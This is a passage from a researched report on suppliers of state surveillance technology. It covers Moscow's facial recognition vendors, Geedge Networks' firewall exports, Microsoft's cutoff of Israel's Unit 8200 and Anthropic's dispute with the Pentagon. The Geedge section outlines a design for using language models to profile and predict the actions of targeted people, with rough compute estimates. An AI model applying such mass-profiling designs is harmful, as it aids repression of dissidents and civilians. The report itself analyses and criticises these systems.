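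The Convention still binds Britain, one of the case studies in Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026). In May 2026 London's Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, at two railway stations used by people going to an anti-immigration march. The force said it had intelligence that someone attending might threaten public safety, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) reports that British watchlists generally consist of custody photographs of wanted people, and that 1.7 million scans in London in early 2026 led to 44 arrests, or one for every 39,000. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* (2026)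 reports that, a month before the march, the court found the force's policy compatible with the rights to privacy, expression and assembly, and rejected the claim that officers had too much discretion over where and against whom they used the cameras. Londoners therefore have a published policy and a court that can enforce it, which Muscovites lack. But Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, objects that Parliament has never explicitly authorised the technology. This matters because the limits on the watchlist are largely in a policy that the police wrote themselves.

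### The algorithms and the chips

Contracts published in 2022 show that Moscow used software from four companies, whose replies Masri reports.

| Company | Background | Product | Reply to Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| NtechLab | Russian; part-owned by the state defence company Rostec from 2018 | FindFace | The metro no longer used its technology as of 2022, and customers manage the software themselves |
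| VisionLabs | Owned by the Russian mobile operator MTS, with headquarters in the Netherlands | Luna Platform | It supplied Moscow through a third party and knew of no use in the metro except for fare payment |
| Tevian | Founded by staff at Moscow State University | FaceSDK | None |
| Synesis | Belarusian | Kipod | No comment, though it had earlier called sanctions against it "unfounded" |

VisionLabs's answer is hard to reconcile with a December 2022 statement by Moscow's transport department that a video system called Sfera used the company's technology. At least 14 of the people detained in the metro said that officials had mentioned Sfera, though VisionLabs may not have known what its customer was doing. Moscow had been using the company's software since 2018, three years before the EU's catch-all clause for surveillance exports became law. The clause might otherwise have applied because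 VisionLabs has its headquarters in the Netherlands.

NtechLab and VisionLabs had used graphics chips from the American company Nvidia, which are standard for training facial recognition software. Synesis had used Intel processors to speed up Kipod. Reuters found no sign that either chipmaker had broken sanctions. Both said they had stopped shipments to Russia in March 2022 and could not always know how customers used their products. NtechLab had also won $40,000 in contests run by a US intelligence research agency in 2017 and 2019, though the agency said its prizes were not endorsements.

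### Sanctions and chip restrictions

The United States restricted chip exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, mainly to weaken Russia's armed forces, but chips kept arriving through other countries. Between April and October 2022, Russian customs recorded at least 129 shipments of Nvidia products, at least 57 of which contained graphics chips. It also recorded Intel products worth at least $457 million. Nvidia said it would stop dealing with any customer that had broken American export law, and Intel said it was looking into the matter.

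The Moscow Times' *Russia sources sanctions-busting $2.6B in tech since invading Ukraine*, which summarises Reuters findings from December 2022, gives two conflicting measures of the effect of sanctions. The US Commerce Department estimated that Russia's access to semiconductors had fallen by nearly 70%, but customs records showed a sharp rise in the declared value of chip imports. Smuggled chips probably cost more, which could explain part of the difference. According to the Cyprus Mail's *The supply chain that keeps tech flowing to Russia* (2022), the records do not show what happened to the parts after they arrived, so they cannot show whether any went into Moscow's surveillance system.

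Even a complete ban would have left the existing system running and its watchlists intact. The city had equipped all its cameras by 2020, and comparing faces takes far less computing power than training the software. A chip shortage could only slow improvements or expansion.

In July 2023, six years after Moscow launched the network, the EU imposed sanctions on NtechLab and Tevian, citing "arbitrary arrests and detentions". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Online gig work is feeding Russia's surveillance machine* (2024) notes that Switzerland had not done the same. The sanctions have little effect on a company whose main customers are Russian public bodies. Customers run NtechLab's software themselves, so the city can presumably keep using what it has. Moscow also had other suppliers.

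Sanctions could do more damage to the companies' foreign business. In the months after the invasion, NtechLab announced a partnership in Bangladesh, a delivery to Sri Lanka and an expansion in Mexico, according to CEPA's *Russia exports digital surveillance despite sanctions*. The EU had not yet sanctioned the company, so these deals do not show that its sanctions failed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) found that both companies had trained their systems with the help of online workers around the world, who did not know what the work was for. EU sanctions forbid people in the bloc to accept pay for this work, but workers elsewhere could replace them.

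### The system in 2026

NtechLab's chief executive said in October 2023 that its facial recognition system was working in 60 Russian regions, up from five in 2021, according to VSquare, an investigative news site. Leaked Kremlin documents show a budget of at least 11.2 billion roubles (more than €111 million at the time) to develop a national video surveillance system between 2024 and 2026. The foreign restrictions may have made this expansion more expensive, but they did not prevent it.

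Officials still justify the cameras as protection against crime. In August 2026 Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said that facial recognition had found more than 30,000 criminals (Vesti.ru, *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*). He also said that car thefts, robberies and burglaries had fallen to a small fraction of their former level, though he gave most of the credit to the police. Some of the 30,000 were no doubt dangerous, but the total does not show how much crime the cameras prevented or how often the police used them on people who had committed no crime.

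That same month, police detained about 140 foreigners in the Moscow metro within a few hours. The interior ministry said they had broken migration law and were listed in a state register, according to Radio Azattyk's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов*. The ministry credited the "newest technology", which the Russian weekly *Argumenty Nedeli* identified as facial recognition.

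There is no comparable recent figure for protesters, and the best evidence about them dates from 2022. A fall in detentions since then would not necessarily mean that the police were more restrained, because people who expect the cameras to recognise them may stay at home. Chernyshov and Krutenko both left Russia.

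## Geedge Networks: predictive surveillance and limits on AI chips

A shortage of foreign chips could not shut down Moscow's existing cameras, but it might slow a company that is still developing its product. The best evidence on this comes from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet censorship and surveillance systems to governments. Leaked files show that in 2024 its researchers were exploring how to use language models to profile "harmful" people and predict their actions. By then, American export rules had cut Chinese companies off from the chips best suited to this work.

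### The company and the leak

Fang Binxing co-founded Geedge in 2018 and is its chief scientist. He is often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's national system for blocking foreign websites. Many of Geedge's engineers came from the MESA Lab, a research group at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to *Geedge & MESA Leak* (Wu, 2025). In September 2025, a hacktivist collective published 572 gibibytes of files from the company and the lab. Most of this was packaged software, but it also included source code, work logs and internal documents, according to *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026).

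Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, runs inside internet providers' data centres. It copies traffic, identifies the apps and websites people are using, and blocks those its operator has chosen. Geedge claims the system can decrypt some traffic, and where it cannot, it records metadata. Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) reports that the system can link activity to an individual subscriber and locate a mobile phone in real time. Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* reports that Geedge was also developing alerts for when a particular person enters a chosen area.

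The files show sales to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, as well as test projects in Xinjiang and two other parts of China. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that Geedge staff in China manage the foreign systems remotely, and that students at the MESA Lab received data about the customers' internet users. A government that buys the system to watch its own people also exposes their data to a foreign company.

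### From internet records to predictions

Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China’s Surveillance Moves Overseas*, analysed minutes and progress reports from Geedge's research teams. Benson and Goldstein, who work at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, describe a design that joins each citizen's internet traffic, location and social ties into a single profile. The researchers wanted to go further:

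1. Link people's physical movements to their online activity in real time.
2. Have a large language model combine these records with browsing histories and social ties.
3. Build behavioural profiles of people deemed "harmful".
4. Anticipate what those people might do next, and with whom.

Xinjiang's police platform depended on huge numbers of officials to follow up on its flags. A language model could do some of their reading and interpreting. Benson and Goldstein acknowledge that nobody outside Geedge knows how well its system works, and that its predictions may be poor.

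Reading everyone's records this way takes a lot of computing power. A language model performs roughly two calculations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside it) for each token, or word fragment, that it reads. Suppose a government wants a model with 10 billion parameters to read 5,000 tokens of records a day about each of 10 million people. That takes

10⁷ people × 5,000 tokens × 2 × 10¹⁰ parameters = 10²¹ calculations a day

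An older Nvidia chip such as the A800 might perform 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ a day, so the government would need about 116 of them. With a model a tenth the size, it would need about 12. If the original model processed only the records of 10,000 people the police already suspected, a single chip could finish in under three hours.

These figures are illustrative and exclude model training. But they suggest that a chip shortage protects the general population more than it protects known dissidents, and that both lose protection as small models improve.

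### What the files say about chips

In the 2024 files, the most recent in the leak, Geedge's researchers discuss "GPU limitations". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips used to train and run most AI models. Benson and Goldstein found that the researchers then changed their approach in two ways.

The researchers turned towards knowledge graphs, an older method that stores facts as links, such as "this person called that person". Searching a knowledge graph takes little computing, but the graph is static and does not interpret a new message or a change in someone's habits as a language model can. The researchers also explored "two-stage fine-tuning" on A800s they already had. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples, which takes far less computing than building a new one. In two stages, developers might train the model first on general material about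 the task and then on a smaller set of labelled cases.

Benson and Goldstein conclude that Geedge's progress "appears to have slowed", and attribute this to American export controls. Their evidence is probably the most direct public evidence that such controls held back an AI surveillance product, because it comes from the developers' own working papers. Customs records and sales figures, the main evidence on Russia and Xinjiang, cannot show what engineers gave up because they lacked chips.

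It is much less certain that the controls caused the slowdown. Benson and Goldstein themselves explain that Chinese demand for chips was surging at the same time, with companies such as Alibaba and Tencent competing for the same supply. A small company might have run short even without export controls, though the controls must have made the shortage worse.

Geedge began building behavioural profiles in 2024, according to LatestLY's *China’s ‘Hydra-Style’ AI Surveillance System Could Predict Future Government Critics*, which summarises a *New York Times* report. Both of the main chip rules were already in force by then, so we can't compare the project's pace before and after them. The evidence of a slowdown is mostly the change of method, which the researchers may have made for other reasons. Knowledge graphs are a natural way to record who knows whom, and many developers combine them with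 language models to reduce errors.

Benson and Goldstein also favour stricter controls, and their conclusions sometimes go beyond their evidence. They write that the controls were "quietly suffocating Beijing's surveillance ambitions" for two years, but one company's notes are too little evidence for such a broad claim. Their short paper quotes only a few words from the files, although other researchers can check the rest because the leak is public. Scarce chips probably changed how Geedge worked, and export controls were probably part of the reason. The length of any delay is unknown, as is whether the methods that needed less computing power were any less useful to the police.

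Benson and Goldstein argue that even a temporary delay is valuable, because it gives democracies time to pass laws, secure their networks and find ways to counter mass data collection. Most of those measures would protect people in democracies, so a dissident in Xinjiang benefits mainly while the delay lasts.

### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) presents the rule as a response to national security concerns, though officials also mentioned human rights abuses when they announced it. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800, which stayed within the limits by exchanging data with other chips more slowly. The slower speed matters when thousands of chips train one large model, but much less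 when a few run a small one. The 2022 rule therefore did little to stop a surveillance company from buying useful chips, and Geedge may well have bought its A800s legally.

In October 2023 BIS restricted the A800 and H800 as well. If export controls slowed Geedge, this rule was probably the main cause, because it cut off new supplies of the chips Geedge's researchers were using. The rule did not affect chips already in China.

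Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send such chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. BIS confirmed this in guidance in May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they had received without a valid licence.

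The United States partly reversed course in January 2026. BIS had reviewed licence applications for China with a presumption of refusal, but it announced that it would consider them case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, if the exporter met certain conditions (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Benson and Goldstein object that officials cannot realistically monitor how Chinese customers use the chips. Even selling to an honest customer could make matters worse, because the chips that customer had been renting would become available to others. Chinese companies placed large orders, but Beijing blocked them, partly to speed up the development of its own chips. The relaxation may therefore have done little for Chinese surveillance companies so far.

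Throughout this period, a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre abroad. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing over the internet was not an export. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule to narrow that gap. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule requires an exporter to have a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or certain other countries. The rule takes effect on publication in the government's official journal, with 90 days' grace for some requirements.

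"Large" means a total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it is processing. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200 chips

That level is sensible for catching companies that train the largest models, but it is far too high to catch most surveillance work. The 116 A800s in the earlier example have a combined TPP of about 580,000, less than 5% of the threshold. A company like Geedge could rent that much computing power abroad without triggering the rule. Lowering the threshold would catch more surveillance, but it would also burden many ordinary businesses, because the chip rules mainly sort chips by speed and customers by country and were not designed to distinguish a police contractor from a hospital.

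### Counter-terrorism law and the firewall in Myanmar

The chip rules would not have stopped the product Geedge exports. It proposed traffic-processing machines, servers and network switches for Myanmar. Benson and Goldstein report no evidence that any foreign customer has received the predictive system.

Since seizing power in February 2021, Myanmar's army has labelled the whole pro-democracy opposition terrorists, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *Myanmar’s repressive use of AI to counter “terrorism”* (2025), a submission to the UN's counter-terrorism rapporteur. Less than two weeks after the coup, the army suspended legal protections against surveillance and searches without a warrant. In March 2023 it added rules to the 2014 Counter-Terrorism Law that let a military-controlled committee intercept communications in real time.

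That same month, the transport and communications ministry was drafting a contract with an unnamed Chinese company for a "secure web gateway". Geedge had already run a pilot from June to November 2022, training government staff and showing them how to block virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get round censorship. It also supplied a list of 55 apps to block first, including the messaging app Signal. Geedge's equipment enabled the army to carry out the interception for which the counter-terrorism rules gave it legal cover.

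The evidence for what followed varies in strength.

| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen telecoms companies installed the system in 26 data centres | Leaked network diagrams and a deployment record from July 2024 | Strong, though one company denies it |
| The authorities used it to block VPNs | Leaked tests, a licence purchase in April 2024, and nationwide blocking from late May | Strong |
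| It can locate individual phone users | Leaked technical documents | Good evidence of the capability, but not of its use |
| It has contributed to arrests, torture and killings | Inference from its capabilities and the army's record | Alleged |
| AI targeting led to at least 1,657 arrests between March and May 2025 | A Facebook post cited by Human Rights Myanmar | Weak |

Frontiir, an internet provider, denied having Geedge equipment on its premises, but Justice For Myanmar says the leaked files prove otherwise. The owner of another operator, ATOM, would neither confirm nor deny having Geedge systems. Several others, including the army-linked operator Mytel, did not respond, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Outside tests support the claim of widespread blocking. Sheffey and colleagues used a connection in Myanmar to try websites mentioned in the leak and found 3,131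 blocked, though such a test cannot show which equipment blocked them.

Justice For Myanmar, a covert activist group, says that Geedge "may be aiding and abetting" crimes against humanity and calls for further investigation. This caution is appropriate because the group does not trace any arrest to Geedge's system. Human Rights Myanmar is less careful. Its summary presents AI surveillance as established fact, but its main table lists only the "potential" AI functions of government databases. Human Rights Myanmar also says that AI in the firewall can understand coded language and sarcasm, but it cites an outside article rather than Geedge's documents.

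A better-documented link between telecoms data and repression in Myanmar does not involve AI. Leaked documents reported by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK show that the mobile operator Telenor gave the army data on some customers and blocked the phones of others, 1,300 customers in all. Justice For Myanmar links Telenor's data to the arrest of two pro-democracy activists, Phyo Zeyar Thaw and Kyaw Min Yu (known as Jimmy). The army executed both in 2022 after a military court convicted them of terrorism offences.

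### Can buyers simply go elsewhere?

European exporters object that a buyer refused by one country will turn to another, and Pakistan shows how easily this can happen. Its first national firewall, installed in 2018, used technology from the Canadian company Sandvine. Sandvine left in 2023 and Geedge replaced it that year, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). The new firewall can block VPNs as well as websites, so Pakistanis seem to have gained little from Sandvine's departure.

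But not all Western suppliers had withdrawn. Geedge's firewall in Pakistan used components from the American company Niagara Networks and the French company Thales. Thales said its product "has nothing to do with the surveillance function" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). If so, withdrawing it might have caused only a short delay. Pakistan also has a separate system for intercepting calls, texts and internet use, built with technology from the German company Utimaco and an Emirati partner. Amnesty International says it lets the government spy on more than four million people at a time. Pakistan's experience therefore shows the effect of one supplier leaving, not of several countries refusing together to supply the technology.

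*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) examines the wider market. An earlier summary of the research, *China is exporting its AI surveillance state*, describes a database of 1,636 facial recognition deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China exports substantially more of this technology than any other country. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to buy it from China, especially after domestic unrest. An earlier version of the paper found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States or in China's exports of other advanced technologies.

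This partly supports the objection, since it shows that repressive governments have a large alternative supplier and tend to buy when they have most reason to fear protest. However, the study does not test whether buyers switched to China because another supplier had refused them. Many may have preferred Chinese products from the start. Its data also end before the chip rules began, and cover facial recognition rather than firewalls or language models. The purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' democratic institutions, but a government that was already becoming more authoritarian might have bought the cameras for that reason.

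Jili (2026), in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, explains that many governments choose Chinese systems because they want an affordable and visible response to crime or terrorism, and because Chinese companies often offer equipment, training, maintenance and finance together. After al-Shabaab gunmen killed dozens of people at a Nairobi shopping centre in 2013, Kenya adopted a surveillance system from Huawei, paid for with a cheap loan from a Chinese state bank. Jili finds limited evidence that such systems have meaningfully reduced crime or terrorism. Looser Western export rules would probably make little difference to a buyer attracted by such a loan, which weakens the argument that democracies should sell surveillance technology to keep China out.

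The objection is strongest when one country acts alone to restrict a finished system that others also make. A refusal may still be right, since it keeps a company from taking part in repression, but it may not protect many people. Advanced chips are harder to replace because so few companies can make them, and Geedge had to use older chips and methods that need less computing power. The advantage of restricting chips will shrink as Chinese chips improve, and Beijing's decision to block the H200 orders suggests that it expects this improvement.

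## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200: monitoring a cloud customer

Geedge's foreign customers keep the equipment they buy, but a cloud customer rents storage and computing power on the supplier's machines, so the supplier can switch the service off. In September 2025 Microsoft switched off services used by Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, which had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed the recordings, and by then the unit had apparently moved them elsewhere.

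The people targeted in Greece, Xinjiang and Moscow were mostly citizens of the country where the surveillance took place, whereas Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza are mostly not Israeli citizens. About 3 million of them live under Israeli military occupation in the West Bank and cannot vote for the government that controls them. Governments generally give their spies more freedom to watch foreigners than citizens, so Israel can argue that this was ordinary foreign intelligence. But an occupying army can also arrest the people it listens to, search their homes and refuse them travel permits, so surveillance in the West Bank can lead to repression much as domestic surveillance can. The comparison has fit Gaza less well since October 2023, because the army has used the recordings there mainly to fight a war.

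### From suspects to a whole population

In 2015 young Palestinians carried out a wave of stabbings and car attacks, and the security services had never heard of many of the attackers. Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer in the command responsible for the West Bank, later wrote that some of them had not known the day before what they would do. An officer who served under Sariel described his response as "tracking everyone, all the time", according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. One system from this period scans text messages in the West Bank and rates the risk of each by whether it contains suspicious words.

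When Sariel took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. That November he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the company's engineers then helped the unit set up a separate, specially secured area of Azure. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* reports that the system began operating in 2022 and typically keeps calls for about a month. Officers can therefore replay the calls of someone who was not a suspect at the time. The recordings include Palestinians' calls to Israeli numbers, so the unit has presumably recorded some Israelis too.

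Leaked Microsoft files show that by July 2025 the Israeli military was storing 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Officers said the unit's goal was to store a million calls an hour. If it reached that rate day and night, and the average call lasted three minutes, a month of calls would come to

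1,000,000 × 24 × 30 × 3 ÷ 60 = 36 million hours

or less than a fifth of the total. The Dutch servers could easily have held the calls of the whole population, but the volume alone does not prove that they did.

Three sources from the unit told the Guardian that officers had used the system to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. Before attacking someone in a crowded area, for example, they would examine the calls of people nearby. Some in the unit said colleagues in the West Bank had used the recordings for blackmail, or to justify detaining people they had no good reason to arrest. The sources are anonymous and the published accounts identify no individual victim, but the claims are more credible because the sources were describing their own unit's misconduct.

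Several of the sources also said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The military says it follows international law and aims to counter terrorism. The system did not prevent the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed nearly 1,200 people, though one failure does not show it never works. The best argument for recording everyone is that officers cannot know in advance whose calls they will need, but those recordings are just as useful to an officer who wants something to hold against an activist.

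### The first review

Microsoft had reason to examine this customer well before the recordings became public. According to SecurityWeek, the Associated Press reported in early 2025 that internal Microsoft data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200. Nearly three months later, Microsoft publicly acknowledged for the first time that it had sold AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war, Fortune reports.

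In that statement, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm. It said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. Those terms require human oversight of AI and forbid harming people unlawfully. Microsoft later explained that they also forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

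Microsoft admitted in the statement that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. Neither gap explains why the review missed the recordings, because they were on Azure. A better explanation is that the review focused on whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza, whereas Unit 8200 had first built the system to watch the West Bank.

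### What a cloud provider can see

The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published their investigation on 6 August 2025. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consultancy. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. He said nobody had opened the Israeli defence ministry's files. The reviewers had used financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

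A provider can learn a good deal from such records, but each type leaves something important unknown.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and bills | Which customer is paying, and how much | What the customer is doing |
| Storage volume and location | How much data there is, and in which country | Whether the files are phone calls, drone video or something else |
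| Type of service | Whether the customer uses storage, translation or other AI tools | Whose words the tools are processing |
| Staff emails and meeting notes | What the customer asked the engineers to build | Anything the customer kept to itself or staff did not write down |

Only the content would show whose calls they were. Cloud companies normally encrypt stored data, and if only the customer has the key, the provider cannot read it. If the provider also has a key, it can read the data, and a promise of privacy may be all that stops it. An AI translation service usually has to process readable text, even if no employee sees it. Smith attributed the limit to Microsoft's privacy commitments and did not mention encryption.

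Those commitments are worth keeping because hospitals, newspapers and campaign groups also rent cloud storage, and a provider that read their files to look for abuse would itself be conducting mass surveillance. Suppliers should not seek the kind of access that Intellexa apparently had to live Predator systems. At the other extreme, a supplier might see almost nothing of an AI model running on a closed government network.

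Microsoft's evidence included the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Much of this must already have been in the company's records in May. A large archive belonging to an eavesdropping agency is a good reason to ask the customer for an explanation, even though it does not prove mass surveillance. Microsoft could set its systems to flag large archives held by such agencies automatically, without opening any files.

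### Why journalists found it first

The journalists had the leaked documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Some of the sources had worked in Unit 8200 and knew what was in the archive. Smith acknowledged that the reporting drew on people outside Microsoft who had information the company "could not access".

That is only part of the explanation, because some Microsoft staff seem to have known a lot. The leaked documents suggest engineers knew the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. Some employees in Israel, including former members of Unit 8200, appear to have known what the project was for. Managers had told engineers not to mention the unit by name.

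In *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, Davies and Abraham (2026) report that senior Microsoft figures worried that some staff in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters. The second review examined whether employees felt torn between loyalty to the company and support for the military after the October 2023 attack. Some may also have held Israeli security clearances that limited what they could tell their American managers. An internal review that relies on interviews works badly when the best-informed employees have such reasons to withhold information.

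Microsoft says its leaders did not know about the phone calls. According to the company, Nadella joined the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes and nobody discussed what the data contained. According to internal records seen by the Guardian, he supported gradually moving up to about 70% of the unit's data to Azure. The records do not show that he knew about the calls. But executives knew that a surveillance agency wanted to put most of its data, including top secret material, on their servers, and this should have prompted them to ask more questions. They also expected hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and "an incredibly powerful brand moment".

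Employees had protested publicly for months before the investigation appeared, and in July 2025 a group of 60 investors demanded better checks on customers who misuse AI. In late August Microsoft fired four employees over protests on its premises, including two who had joined a sit-in at Smith's office. The Jerusalem Post reported that the company cited safety concerns and serious breaches of its policies. In a shareholder proposal, IPJC (2026) complains that the misuse was found by the Guardian rather than through Microsoft's human rights due diligence.

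### What Microsoft cut off, and where the recordings went

Microsoft disabled certain Azure subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It has not published a full list or the complete findings, which the American digital rights group EFF and four other organisations requested in May 2026. The rest of its business with the ministry continued. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by Microsoft workers, called the decision "unprecedented" but complained that it covered only a few services for a single unit, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

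The recordings were probably gone before the cut-off. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, report that Unit 8200 appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions, so the destination is unconfirmed. The cut-off came seven weeks after the article, and copying all 11,500 terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 11 days.

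Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* reports that Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up its data and lost nothing. The officials had an interest in playing down the damage, but there is evidence that Israel had prepared. In 2022 its justice ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* reports that a senior officer replied "Of course" in mid-2025 when asked whether the army was ready for American companies to withdraw.

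The military's public statements are less convincing. +972 Magazine reports that after the August article, the military denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data. But Microsoft had already acknowledged selling Azure cloud services to the defence ministry, and in September it found evidence that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands.

If the recordings did go to Amazon, Amazon may find it harder to intervene than Microsoft did. Amazon and Google won a $1.2 billion Israeli government cloud contract, called Nimbus, in 2021. *‘No Restrictions’ and a Secret ‘Wink’* (Abraham, 2025) reports that both companies agreed to disregard their own terms of service. They also reportedly agreed to warn Israel if a foreign court secretly ordered them to hand over its data. According to The Wire, the warning would be a small payment based on the dialling code of the court's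 country, so an order from the United States (+1) would trigger a payment of 1,000 shekels. Google told The Intercept that Nimbus customers do accept its terms of service, and that the contract is not aimed at sensitive intelligence or military work. Outsiders cannot settle that disagreement without the full contract.

### Switching off a service

Switching off a service is easier than recalling a product. Microsoft could end Unit 8200's access without Israel's agreement. By contrast, Israel's defence ministry cannot retrieve a copy of Pegasus by revoking an export licence, and EU sanctions did not disable the facial recognition software in Moscow.

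Switching off a service does not erase what the customer has already learned or copied. Storage is fairly easy to replace, and one source told +972 Magazine that Azure cost the unit significantly more than buying its own servers would have. A customer would lose more if it depended on something few other suppliers offer, such as an especially capable AI model. Once a customer has left, the supplier can no longer see what the customer is doing or threaten to cut it off.

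Microsoft might have achieved more by freezing the archive as soon as it had credible evidence. That would have stopped the unit from copying the recordings and preserved them for a court. It would also have cut off an army's intelligence during a war, largely on the word of anonymous sources, and people could have died if the system really was preventing attacks. A milder contract term could let the supplier block new uploads while it investigates, which would stop the archive from growing but leave the customer with access to what it already had.

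*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) argues that companies need to act as a check on surveillance because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies. It also warns that agencies may avoid foreign suppliers if suppliers often withdraw their services. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports estimates that Israeli defence computing units had already moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google in the months before May 2026. According to the article, those companies are believed to have accepted terms that make it hard for them to cancel. If suppliers withdraw more often, governments will pay more for contracts that prevent it.

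### Microsoft's changes in 2026

Globes reported that Microsoft sent investigators to Israel in spring 2026 to examine its work with the defence ministry, including other units' use of Azure. The head of its Israeli business, Alon Haimovich, left at the end of May, and several managers responsible for governance also left. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praises Haimovich's record and does not mention an investigation.

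Microsoft published its final account in June. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. The company had given the ministry a chance to show that it was using the disabled services properly. It still supplied the ministry with software, Azure and AI services, including translation. The summary promises five changes:

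- stricter human rights checks before Microsoft signs contracts for national security work
- a review of how it oversees employees with security clearances in certain countries
- periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security, and of how they apply as projects or political circumstances change
- clearer guidance for employees on what its policies forbid and when to raise a question
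- a channel through which employees can report misuse, anonymously if they wish

The changes on clearances and reporting are the most promising, because they address the failure to get information to headquarters. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) had argued that the long occupation and years of reports of abuse already gave Microsoft ample reason for closer checks. The promise to reconsider what triggers extra due diligence partly answers that criticism. But the summary does not specify the new triggers or provide for an outside body to check whether the changes work.

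The ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and Globes reports that both sides want to continue on a smaller scale. On 7 December a coalition of legal groups warned Microsoft a second time that its remaining contracts probably contribute to violations of international law, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

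The same day, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care, prayer or family visits. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports their claim that Microsoft servers in the Netherlands handle the app's security and login functions. The evidence is a set of technical logs, which again came from a Microsoft whistleblower and which Amnesty International's Security Lab has reviewed.

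## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a supplier's refusal to allow domestic mass surveillance

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, set limits on military use in advance, whereas Microsoft restricted a military customer only after journalists had exposed what the customer was doing. Anthropic's terms prohibited the US Department of Defense from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the department excluded it as a national security risk. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully, partly because they applied different statutes.

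No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used Claude to watch Americans. The dispute is over who gets to rule it out.

### Cheap analysis of data the government already has

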